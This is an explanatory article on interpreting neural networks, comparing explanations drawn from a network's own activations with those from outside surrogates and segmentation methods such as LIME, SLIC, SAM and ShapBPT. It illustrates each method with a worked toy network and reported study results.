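# Explaining a neural network from its own representations or with an external surrogate

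## Where an outside model can enter an explanation

A neural network is a computer program that uses many simple arithmetic steps to turn an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the rules for those steps by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Developers need only design that training process, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), and they rarely understand how the finished network works.

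Explaining a network means finding, after training, some account of why it produced the output it did. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes a medical case that shows why people want such an account. Neural networks predicted which pneumonia patients were in danger much better than older methods did, but the patient records used to train them contained a misleading pattern. Patients with asthma died less often because doctors treated them sooner and watched them more closely. A model that relied on this pattern would rate asthma as protective, and the error would not show up in its accuracy score.

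An explanation of a neural network can draw on the network's own weights and activations, or on a separate model built or borrowed for the purpose. Most practical methods use both.

### A network small enough to work through by hand

A neural network consists of layers. The first layer holds the input as numbers, such as the colour values of a photograph's pixels. Later layers contain neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds the products and a constant called the *bias*, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's *activation*. Training fixes the weights and biases for all inputs, while the activations change with each input. The activations between input and output make up the network's *representation* of an input.

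Take a toy network whose input is an image cut into four regions. The inputs x1 to x4 record whether each region is present (1) or absent (0). There are two neurons and one output, which could be the network's score for the label "dog":

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x3)

output = 4·h1 + h2

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero, so ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(−1) = 0. We can work out how h1 behaves by trying every case.

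| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One region alone brings the sum just to zero, so h1 fires only when x1 and x2 are both present. With all four regions present, h1 and h2 both equal 1 and the output is 4 + 1 = 5. Without x1 the output drops to 1, and without x3 it drops to 4. Removing x4 changes nothing, because x4 isn't connected to either neuron.

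Real networks are seldom this simple. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) treats as naive any design that, like h1, uses one neuron per pair of inputs, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. If only a few inputs are on at a time, a network needs far fewer neurons. It can connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and average the activations of several neurons to tell whether both inputs in a given pair are on. These neurons have a bias of −1, as h1 does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that they fire when at least two of their inputs are on. The activation of one such neuron does not reveal which inputs those are.

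### What an explanation of one output contains

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) treats an explanation of one output as text or an image that gives a person a qualitative understanding of how parts of the input, such as words or image patches, relate to the prediction. The explanation describes the model rather than the world, so an account of why a network labelled a photograph "wolf" may contain nothing true about wolves.

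Even full knowledge of a model does not always determine a single explanation of its output. Camburu constructs a film-review scorer with four rules: return 0.9 if the text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", otherwise 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" scores 0.7. One explanation is that only "nice" mattered, since it triggered the rule. Another gives "good" some credit, since without "nice" the score would fall only to 0.6 rather than 0. Both describe the rules correctly, and Camburu shows that two widely used families of explanation methods aim at different ones, though this difference is usually left unstated. Some disagreements between methods therefore arise because the methods address different questions.

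### Four steps, each with a choice

Producing an explanation takes four steps: choosing the units in which to state it, scoring each unit's contribution to the output, putting the scored units into a form that a reader can follow, and checking the result. Published frameworks divide the work similarly. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) separates constructing a set of concepts, measuring their importance and interpreting them, and then tests the three steps together. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into decomposing a network, describing the components and validating the descriptions.

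An outside model can enter at any of these places. A segmentation algorithm can supply the units by cutting a photograph into superpixels, small patches of similar pixels, without using the network under study. The units can also come from the network's own activations, such as that of the neuron h1. The scores can come from the weights of a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the network's outputs, or from the network's own weights. In the toy network, h1 supplied 4 of the 5 points because its activation of 1 is multiplied by a weight of 4.

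Putting the explanation into words also involves a choice between the network and an outside source. A reader can look at an image region directly, but a neuron needs a name, which may come from a person, a second language model or, if the target network is itself a language model, the target. To check the explanation, a researcher can switch off a unit inside the network and measure the change in the output, or give the explanation to an outside judge and see whether the judge can use it to predict the network's outputs.

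*ConSim* takes concepts and their scores from the classifier being explained, but uses outside language models to label some concepts and test the explanations. Poché and colleagues extracted concepts from the activations in the second-to-last layer of each text classifier. They scored the concepts with the classifier's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a concept grows stronger. They described each concept either by listing the words that activated it most or by matching it to labels written by a separate language model, OpenAI's o1. To test the explanations, they had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, predict the classifier's answers on new texts. The choice of test affected which method looked best. One extraction technique did well on several standard metrics, but its concepts were less useful for predicting the classifier's behaviour.

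The table places five common approaches by where their material comes from.

| Method | Units | Scores | Words | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with superpixels | Outside: an algorithm groups similar pixels | Outside: a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs | None; the reader looks at the regions | Queries only |
| Gradient maps | Single pixels, as the input supplies them | Inside: the network's own weights | None; the reader looks at the map | Weights |
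| Concept vectors | Mixed: directions in the network's activations, found with example images that a person picked | Inside: how the output responds to a move along the direction | Outside: the person's name for the examples | Activations and weights |
| Sparse autoencoders | Mixed: a second network, trained to rewrite the target's activations as a few features from a large dictionary | Inside: the effect of each feature on the output | Outside: usually a language model's label | Activations and weights |
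| A language model's own account | Whatever the account mentions | Only what the account asserts | Inside: the target network writes them | Text output only |

The last row distinguishes the source of an explanation from the access needed to obtain it. A model's own account comes from inside the model, but obtaining it requires only the access any customer has.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

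An explanation can be good in three quite different respects, and a high mark in one of them says little about the others.

*Fidelity* is the agreement between a surrogate's outputs and the target network's outputs. The toy network has only sixteen possible inputs, so a lookup table with sixteen rows would have perfect fidelity but contain nothing that corresponds to h1. High fidelity also doesn't show that a surrogate has captured what makes the network accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted surrogates to networks that predict numerical quantities and found that some high-fidelity surrogates predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

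*Faithfulness* is the accuracy with which an explanation describes what the network computes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from criminal justice. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the American data. A surrogate that uses race could reproduce most of the model's predictions, and so have fairly high fidelity, but its explanation "this person is black" would be false because the model does not use race. Rudin argues that something close to this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

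Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define this distinction formally in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation is faithful in their stronger, "explanatory" sense to the extent that the intermediate values it specifies at each layer match the network's activations over a given set of inputs. "Behavioural" faithfulness requires only that the outputs match, so the lookup table is faithful only in this weaker sense.

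*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives the example of a language model asked to solve 2x + 5 = 15. The model will give the right answer and a derivation that is plausible because people solve the equation that way. The network may still have computed the answer differently.

Plausibility is the easiest of these qualities to mistake for another. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because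 people who could tell whether the explanation was faithful would already understand the model.

Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can change with the task and the model.

### The case for each side

The first argument for an outside explainer is that most users of the leading language models cannot see inside them. These users receive text and, at best, the probabilities of a few likely next words, as Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) observe in *Surrogate Fidelity*. The Claude and GPT-5 families do not release even those probabilities. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model fitted surrogates to medical risk models that it could only query,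 taking a median of 16 minutes per run. The surrogates differed from the audited models by an average of 0.126 in log-odds, a logarithmic scale for probabilities, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's surrogates. Near a risk of one half, a difference of 0.126 is about three percentage points. The paper reports these figures under the heading "Faithfulness", but they measure fidelity, which is agreement between outputs.

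An external surrogate can also make explanations easier to read. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that explanations should use units that people understand, whatever features the model uses. They also argue that a method that treats every model as a black box lets users compare very different models on equal terms.

The drawback of using an outside model is that the explanation describes something other than the network. If its units are fixed in advance, they may be unable to express the real reason for a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent superpixels can explain it. Rudin objects more generally that a surrogate that matched the original everywhere could replace it, so any surrogate that differs from the original must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate is right 90 per cent of the time, a user cannot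 tell which cases are in the other 10 per cent.

Using an open model as a surrogate for a closed one has the same weakness. Chlenski and colleagues gave eleven language models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then removed one sentence at a time to measure how much each answer shifted. They measured agreement with r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a linear fit to the other model's numbers explains. Between open and closed models, the median r² was 0.67 for the answers and 0.40 for the effects of removing sentences. Two models often gave similar answers even when different sentences influenced them. Part of the gap arises because agreement on the answers is easy to reach. The gap narrowed when the researchers accounted for the correct answer, and it reversed for questions that both models got right.

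An inside explanation avoids this problem, because its subject is the network itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that this situation is unusual for a science, because researchers can read every weight and activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point in the computation. Researchers can directly test a claim that h1 detects x1 and x2 together, in a way that they cannot test a claim about a surrogate.

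But explaining a network from its internals requires access to its weights, and access does not make the numbers meaningful. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that analyses of internal mechanisms are resource-intensive and often incomplete, since an analyst may find one pathway behind a behaviour and miss the others. Internal numbers can also mislead. Chlenski and colleagues found that attention weights, which record how strongly a language model draws on each part of a text, were nearly the same from one open model to the next (median r² of about 0.9) but barely predicted which sentences changed the answers.

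Jacovi and Goldberg argue that both sides should stop expecting a perfectly faithful explanation. Any explanation simplifies, so each will fail on some input, and it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and range of inputs. This seems right, and it partly weakens Rudin's objection, though not in a courtroom or a hospital, where the case at hand may be one where the explanation fails.

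An explanation built from a network's own representations also reproduces whatever the network has learned badly. Sharkey and colleagues cite image classifiers that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and others that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. An explanation that uses the fish classifier's own units will therefore include fingers, which is useful for an auditor to discover. But a reader who wanted the picture divided into fish, hand and water may find that the network doesn't represent them separately.

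## Dividing the input into regions

An explanation built from regions can be no more detailed than the regions themselves. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, divides a photograph into patches, hides random selections of them, usually by painting them a single colour, and records the network's output each time. It then fits a linear model to those outputs to give each patch a weight. Because two pixels in the same patch are always shown or hidden together, no number of trials can separate their effects.

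### How a wrong cut misleads

In the toy network, x1 and x2 together add 4 to the output, and x3 adds 1. Suppose an algorithm merges x1 and x2 into one region, s1, and keeps x3 as a separate region, s2. Since x1 and x2 now always have the same value, h1 = ReLU(2·s1 − 1), which is 0 when s1 is 0 and 1 when s1 is 1. The network reduces to:

output = 4·s1 + s2

A linear model with weights of 4 and 1 perfectly fits the outputs for every image that the method can produce, but it does not show that x1 contributes nothing without x2.

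Now suppose the algorithm merges x2 and x3 into a region t.

| x1 | t | output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |

Hiding t lowers the output from 5 to 0, so the merged region looks indispensable. An analyst cannot tell that half of it, x3, adds 1 point on its own, while the other half contributes only when x1 is present.

The fit of the linear model does not show whether the regions are right, and in this example both wrong divisions fit better than the right one. With the right division, into four separate regions, the best linear model explains only 69 per cent of the variation in the output over the sixteen possible images, because a plain sum cannot express the rule that x1 and x2 count only together. Merging x1 and x2 raises that share to 100 per cent, and merging x2 and x3 raises it to 76 per cent.

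### Superpixels

LIME's default segmentation algorithm is quickshift. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), quickshift treats each pixel as a point in five dimensions, three for colour and two for position, and looks for clusters of points. *FuSS* (2022) describes the algorithm as starting with every pixel as its own superpixel, then joining the closest ones within a set radius. The user chooses the radius, and the number of regions then depends on the image.

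SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) works the other way round, since the user asks for a number of regions, k. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) sets out the steps. For an image of N pixels, SLIC places k centres on a regular grid with a spacing of S = √(N/k). It shifts each centre to the flattest spot within a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, so that no region starts on an edge. Then it assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, searching only a window of 2S × 2S pixels around each centre. "Nearest" combines colour and position:

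D = √(d_c² + (d_s/S)²·m²)

Here d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels, and m sets how much distance counts.

For an image of 224 × 224 pixels and 49 requested regions, S is 32. One pixel lies 16 pixels from centre A, with a colour difference of 12, and 24 pixels from centre B, with a colour difference of 6. With m = 10, its distance is 13 to A and about 9.6 to B, so it joins B, the closer match in colour. With m = 40, the distances are about 23.3 and 30.6, so it joins A. Changing m, which is unrelated to the target network, therefore moves the pixel from one unit of the explanation to another.

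Both algorithms assume that neighbouring pixels of similar colour play the same role for the network. That is often reasonable for a photograph of a dog on grass, but *FuSS* notes that SLIC can ignore the natural edges in an image. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) reports that LIME's quickshift regions fail on several kinds of image, including noisy images, images where one object partly covers another, and images with patterns such as a zebra's stripes. Medical scans are a particular concern because different organs can have nearly the same brightness.

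### Regions from a segmentation model

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023, is a neural network trained on a very large set of images to outline objects. A user can point to an object or let SAM outline everything it detects. Its regions follow objects instead of patches of colour, so a person can usually name them. They also reflect what SAM has learned, which may differ from what the target network has learned.

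*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses SAM to outline the objects in an image and treats each outlined object as one concept. It scores each object by how much the prediction changes when that object is added to various combinations of the others. The paper applies this method to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on two collections of photographs, ImageNet and COCO.

Two tests measured how good the ranking was. *Insertion* starts from a hidden image and reveals the regions from most to least important, while *deletion* starts from the full image and hides them in the same order. Each score is the area under the curve of the network's confidence. A good ranking has a high insertion score, because confidence rises early, and a low deletion score, because confidence falls early.

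On ImageNet, Explain Any Concept scored 83.4 for insertion, against 76.6 for LIME on superpixels, the next best method. On COCO the scores were 83.4 and 79.0. The deletion scores were much closer: 23.8 against 25.3 on ImageNet, and 16.6 against 17.3 on COCO. Part of the gain came from the surrogate rather than the regions. The method also replaces LIME's linear model with a more flexible one, and its insertion scores fell when Sun and colleagues put a linear model back.

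Six graduate students also judged which of eight explanations was easiest to understand. At least two of the three judges for each image agreed on 184 of 200 images, and they favoured Explain Any Concept on 137. This is evidence that its explanations are plausible to people, not that they are faithful to the network. Sun and colleagues concede that badly drawn outlines weaken the method, and found signs that SAM does worse on some unfamiliar kinds of image.

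SAM often outlines the same thing at several scales, such as a car, its door and its windscreen. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, turned this into a feature of their method, DSEG-LIME, which sorts the outlines into a tree before LIME uses them:

1. SAM segments the image from a grid of 32 points per side.
2. The method discards segments smaller than 500 pixels.
3. For each pair of segments, it calculates what share of one lies inside the other. A segment that lies largely inside a bigger one becomes its child.
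4. The top level of the tree supplies the regions, and any leftover area joins the nearest region.
5. If the user wants more detail, the method splits the most important regions into their children and scores the image again.

Knab and colleagues tested the top level of the tree on 100 ImageNet photographs with the classifier EfficientNetB4. They tuned four conventional algorithms to produce about as many regions as SAM, 21 per image on average, so that no method gained from having fewer or larger regions. Each explanation consisted of up to three regions. Keeping only those regions preserved the classifier's prediction on 77 images for DSEG-LIME, 74 for SLIC and 79 for watershed, the last two being conventional algorithms. Removing them changed the prediction on 72 images for DSEG-LIME and on 33 to 44 for the others.

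The contrast makes sense if the classifier can recognise a dog from part of its body. A few superpixels on the animal are enough to preserve the classification, but removing them leaves other parts visible, whereas removing a SAM region removes the whole animal. DSEG-LIME's explanations also covered slightly more of the image, which makes any removal more damaging to the prediction.

DSEG-LIME did not always do better than conventional algorithms. On a test where regions are removed one by one and lower scores are better, it scored 1.12 with LIME's standard fitting, worse than SLIC's 0.81, but 0.44 to 0.50 with three variants of LIME. The 87 people in the user study, however, rated its explanations highest, with an average of 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the next best algorithm and 1.99 for quickshift. Knab and colleagues warn that conventional algorithms may still do better where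 finding the meaningful features takes specialist knowledge.

The method needs to sort the outlines. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) point out in *ShapBPT* that SAM's automatic mode returns a flat list of masks, many of which overlap, with no record of which mask belongs inside which. The masks therefore neither divide the image into separate parts nor form a hierarchy. In the toy network, suppose SAM returned one mask covering x1 and x2 and another covering x2 and x3. To hide the first mask and show the second, the method would have to hide and show x2 at the same time. x4 lies in neither mask, so no trial would test it.

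ShapBPT scores regions with a formula that shares out the network's output among nested groups of pixels, so it needs a strict hierarchy. Instead of repairing SAM's masks, Rashid and colleagues build a *binary partition tree* from the pixels up. At each step the algorithm merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of:

(squared colour range) × (area) × √(perimeter)

The colour term favours uniform regions, and the area term keeps the tree balanced. An image of n pixels becomes a single region after n − 1 merges. ShapBPT then works down the tree, splitting the region with the most credit at each step, until it reaches its limit on queries to the network. Unlike LIME, which keeps its regions fixed, ShapBPT divides the image more finely where the network responds.

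Good early cuts matter because the number of queries rises steeply with depth. Splitting every region takes a total of 2 queries for one level, 10 for two, 42 for three and 170 for four. A tree whose first few cuts follow an object's outline needs many fewer queries than one that halves the image along straight lines.

Rashid and colleagues compared the two kinds of tree on seven tasks, including object detection and finding defects in photographs of hazelnuts. The colour-based tree generally did better, although the straight-line tree did slightly better on insertion with ResNet-50. In a separate check on 100 images, dropping the colour term reduced the best overlap with a human outline of the object by 24.4 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for the perimeter term.

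Overlap with a human outline is a doubtful test of an explanation, since a classifier may rely on the background or on one part of the object. The team therefore also tested an artificial model whose output is the visible share of the object, and the colour-based tree performed best there too. But that model depends on the object's exact outline by construction, which is the case that suits the tree best. When 20 students ranked four methods on four images each, ShapBPT came first in 51 per cent of rankings, with a clear lead over the straight-line tree but only a marginal one over LIME.

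### A test on scanned documents

Scanned pages show how the assumptions behind these methods differ, because a page has layout and text but few objects or patches of colour. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scans in 16 categories. They then used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three similar-looking categories that the classifier often confused. They varied only the segmentation.

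The study compared quickshift and SLIC with several ways of dividing a page that were designed for documents. One used the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text. Another used a 4 × 4 grid that ignored the page's content. The rest kept the text boxes whole and divided the remaining area with a grid. LIME painted hidden regions black, and the number of trials ranged from 100 to 8,000.

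*Consistency* is how well the rankings from repeated runs agree, where 1 means the same order every time. *Local fit* is R², the share of the variation that the linear model explains. Insertion and deletion are defined as before and range from 0 to 1.

| Segmentation | Consistency (higher is better) | Local fit (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
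| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, rest in a 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes, rest in a 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes, rest in a 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
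| Text boxes, rest in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes alone did best on insertion and deletion, the plain grid was the most consistent, and text boxes with a single background region had the best fit. The rankings differ because each measure depends on something besides how well the input is divided.

Consistency depends heavily on the number of regions, because with more regions LIME has more weights to estimate from the same number of trials, and chance has more influence on the ranking. Telnoff and colleagues found that stability fell as the number of regions grew, and the three finest grids were less consistent than SLIC even though they followed the text boxes. This also explains how a grid that ignores content could come first. Stable weights can still describe the network poorly. In the toy network, running all sixteen combinations gives the same weights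 every time, but the linear model misses 31 per cent of the variation.

Local fit rises when regions act independently or when one region dominates. Where the rest of the page forms a single region, hiding it turns most of the page black. This probably causes much of the variation, and a linear model can capture it easily. The same segmentation had the worst deletion score and the second-worst insertion score in the study. Fit may also improve just because there are more regions. The study placed no penalty on complexity, and without one, a linear model matches its own sample more closely as regions are added. This could be why R² rises again from 0.244 to 0.285 as the grid gets finer.

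An explanation can get a good deletion score even if it ranks the regions badly. Quickshift had the second-best deletion score and the worst insertion score. A likely explanation is that black fragments scattered over a page disrupt classification regardless of which fragments are blacked out. Confidence then drops sharply early in the deletion test and returns only late in the insertion test, even if the order is close to random. Scoring a random order on the same regions would show how much of the result comes from the ranking.

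Text boxes still seem better than a coarse grid, since they beat it on fit, insertion and deletion. But this comparison may also be unfair, because margins and blank space belong to no text box and so probably stay visible throughout. An insertion test is easier when it starts from a page with missing text than when it starts from solid black.

Many RVL-CDIP pages carry identification codes that give away their category, and earlier research found that classifiers relied on these codes in 25 to 50 per cent of predictions. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages, and LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region on 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels, LIME ranked the code among the top five regions on only five of those 15 pages, and the code's average rank on the other ten was about 39. SLIC can merge a small code with blank paper or split it across several regions, and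 either dilutes the code's weight. The comparison covers only pages where text boxes found the code, so it does not measure how often SLIC finds codes that text boxes miss.

### Regions from activation maps

The layers of a network that processes images compute a set of activations for each cell of a coarse grid over the image, so the activations of any one unit form a map of positions in the image. The cells where the unit is strongly active form a region, without the use of an outside algorithm to divide the image.

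*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) obtained such maps from CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches images with text. CLIP divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 16 × 16 grid of squares and represents each square with 1,024 numbers. Choi and Lim trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on those numbers, then used a filter to select the 3,103 features likely to be interpretable. Each feature's activations across the squares serve as a rough mask.

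Choi and Lim compared the masks with human labels on 2,000 images from ADE20K, a collection with 150 labelled categories such as people, sky and buildings. A map scores 1 if it ranks every pixel of the category above every other pixel. The autoencoder's maps averaged 0.399, ahead of attention maps from two models that combine vision and language, LLaVA-NeXT (0.302) and BLIP-2 (0.098). For each category, they used labelled training images to pick the feature that matched best, so the score does not show that someone could tell what a feature covers without labels. Accuracy was also lower on small objects because each square is 14 pixels wide.

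These regions are crude outlines, but they record distinctions the network makes. Choi and Lim report separate features for commercial airliners, military aircraft and jets, and for aircraft landing and flying, whereas a concept method based on SAM found "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky". Features can also overlap without difficulty, because two of them may describe different properties of the same pixels. But overlap becomes a problem when a method hides pixels to test a feature, because everything else in the same squares is hidden too.

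In their test on the ImageNet category "freight car", hiding the squares where a "freight train" feature was active reduced CLIP's match between image and label from 0.25 to 0.20, and keeping only those squares raised it to 0.27. Hiding the squares for railway tracks or graffiti made almost no difference. This explanation of CLIP comes from its own representations, except for the trained dictionary. If the same regions were used to explain another classifier, they would be as external to it as SAM's regions.

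*P-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, 2025) takes activation maps from a small auxiliary classifier, ResNet-18, rather than from the target network it explains. It trains a module to combine these into one map of important areas for each category. Training masks an image with the module's map, passes the result to the target network, and adjusts the module to keep the target's confidence high while highlighting as little of the image as possible. The auxiliary network therefore limits which shapes the map can take, and the target network determines which of them are highlighted.

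An earlier method, T-TAME, uses the same module with maps from the target itself, so the two methods can be compared almost directly. In this comparison, using maps from outside the target made the explanations only a little worse. For a ResNet-50, masking the image with the resulting explanation map lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 8.35 per cent with borrowed maps and 7.81 per cent with its own, where a smaller drop is better. For a vision transformer, a different type of network, the borrowed maps did slightly better on this measure (7.50 against 8.19) but worse at identifying the most important pixels.

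The two networks had, however, learned from the same photographs. When Ntrougkas and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier trained on a subset with only ten categories and 1 per cent of the images, the results held up for the full map. They worsened in the harder test, which kept only the top 15 per cent of pixels, with the average drop rising from 77.5 to 84.3 per cent. The maps do depend on the target, since they changed sharply when the researchers scrambled the ResNet-50's weights.

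### Signs of a bad cut and what to try next

The simplest check is to run the explanation several times with different random trials. If the ranking of regions changes, there are too many regions for the number of trials, and the analyst can run more trials or merge some regions. If the ranking is stable across runs but changes under another segmentation, it depends partly on how the input was divided, and the analyst should report only the findings that hold under both segmentations.

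A single region that gets nearly all the credit is worth examining further, even when the linear model fits perfectly. DSEG-LIME and ShapBPT can split such a region automatically. In the toy network, splitting s1 separates x1 from x2. Hiding either one lowers the output by 4, and hiding both also lowers it by 4. Since the separate losses sum to 8, x1 and x2 must interact, which the merged region concealed.

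When a highlighted patch straddles two objects or cuts across an obvious boundary, the analyst needs to divide the image differently. Text boxes suit documents, and SAM suits everyday photographs. For specialist images, Hryniewska and colleagues let the user draw an outline, such as the edge of a skin lesion, or upload one made by an expert. Their tool then divides the areas inside and outside the outline separately, so no superpixel can cross it. If the analyst suspects that the model relies on one detail, such as an identification code, the quickest test is to make that detail its own region, hide it and see whether the prediction changes.

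Sometimes no division of an image into regions can explain a prediction, because it depends on a property such as colour rather than on location. Hryniewska and colleagues examined a skin-lesion classifier that was right only 64.6 per cent of the time. It labelled one lesion a melanocytic naevus, a common mole, with 54.8 per cent confidence. When they changed only the lesion's colour, the classifier labelled it a benign keratosis with 99.8 per cent confidence. A map of regions could have highlighted the lesion in both cases without showing that colour was the reason for the new diagnosis.

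## Scoring the regions with a fitted surrogate

Once an image is divided into regions, LIME scores them by hiding many random combinations of regions and fitting a simple model to the network's outputs. A simpler method is to hide one region at a time and record how far the output falls, but this fails when any one of several regions is enough for the prediction. If either ear is enough for the label "dog", hiding one ear changes nothing, so both ears score zero. Ribeiro and colleagues met this problem in a test on decision trees, where removing one feature at a time often left the prediction unchanged.

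### LIME step by step

*What does LIME really see in images?* describes the default procedure for images:

1. LIME divides the image into d regions.
2. It draws 1,000 random masks. A mask is a list of d ones and zeros, and a coin toss decides whether each region stays (1) or disappears (0).
3. For each mask it builds an image in which each hidden region takes on its own average colour. The user can choose a fixed colour, such as black, instead.
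4. It runs the network on each image and records the score for the label in question, usually a probability.
5. It gives each mask a weight, which is smaller the more regions the mask hides.
6. It fits a linear model to the scores and reads off one coefficient per region. The display usually highlights the five regions with the largest positive coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues state the general aim as finding the surrogate g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L is the error of g as an imitation of the network f, weighted by closeness π, and Ω is a penalty on complexity. For the default linear model, this means choosing the coefficients β that minimise:

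Σᵢ πᵢ · (f(xᵢ) − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ · Σⱼ βⱼ²

Here xᵢ is the i-th masked image, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if region j is visible in it. The weight πᵢ equals exp(−D²/2ν²), where D is 1 minus the square root of the share of regions visible. The *kernel width* ν is 0.25 by default. The last term pulls the coefficients towards zero. With λ = 1, it would shrink them by a fifth in a fit to 16 equally weighted masks, but by less than 0.5% in a fit to 1,000. The original paper used a different penalty, which limited the explanation to a fixed number of regions.

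The toy network has only sixteen possible masks, so we can use them all. With equal weights and no penalty, the best linear fit is:

surrogate = −1 + 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 1·x3 + 0·x4

The coefficients for x3 and x4 are exact. The coefficient of 2 for x1 is an average, since x1 adds 4 when x2 is visible and nothing when x2 is hidden. The surrogate's prediction is off by exactly 1 on every mask. For the full image, it predicts 4 instead of 5. The squared error is therefore always 1, and the network's outputs have a variance of 3.25, so R² is 1 − 1/3.25, or about 0.69.

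Merging x2 and x3 into one region t raises R² to about 0.76, even though it hides their different roles. The surrogate becomes −1 + 2·x1 + 3·t, and every prediction is still off by exactly 1. R² is higher only because x2 and x3 now appear and disappear together, which raises the variance of the outputs to 4.25.

### What the coefficients converge to

Random sampling makes LIME's coefficients vary from run to run, but they settle towards fixed values as the number of masks grows. *What does LIME really see in images?* derives these values. When the kernel is wide enough for all masks to count equally, the coefficient of region j is:

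2 × (average output when region j is visible − average output over all masks)

In the toy network, the average output is 2.5 when x1 is visible and 1.5 overall, which gives the coefficient of 2 found above. The formula also implies that if a model is the sum of two simpler models, each of its coefficients is the sum of the corresponding coefficients in those models.

The same paper tests the theory on a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is bright. If the whole shape lies in one region, that region gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape spans p regions, each gets about 1/2^(p−1) under a wide kernel, so two regions get a half each and five get a sixteenth. A region that contains only a sliver of the shape counts as much as one with most of it. This is correct for a detector that needs every pixel, but cutting an object into more pieces makes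 each piece look less important.

The proof guarantees convergence only when the number of masks is at least on the order of d⁷ · e^(4/ν²). At the default width, the second factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷, so the guarantee covers no feasible run. But the bound seems very pessimistic, since runs with 1,000 masks came close to the predicted values for the shape detector.

LIME for text, which removes words instead of regions, has a similar limit. But *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) applies it to a small language classifier and finds a case where it reveals more than the network's attention weights do. A word can receive a lot of attention but have no influence on the output because a later step cancels its contribution, so LIME gives it a coefficient near zero.

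Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models where they already knew which inputs determined each prediction. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions to classify book and DVD reviews, and limited the models to at most ten words for any one prediction. On average, LIME's explanations recovered more than 90 per cent of the words the models used. These models are far simpler than a deep network. The units of the explanation were also the models' own inputs, so the test doesn't cover errors caused by badly chosen regions.

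### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

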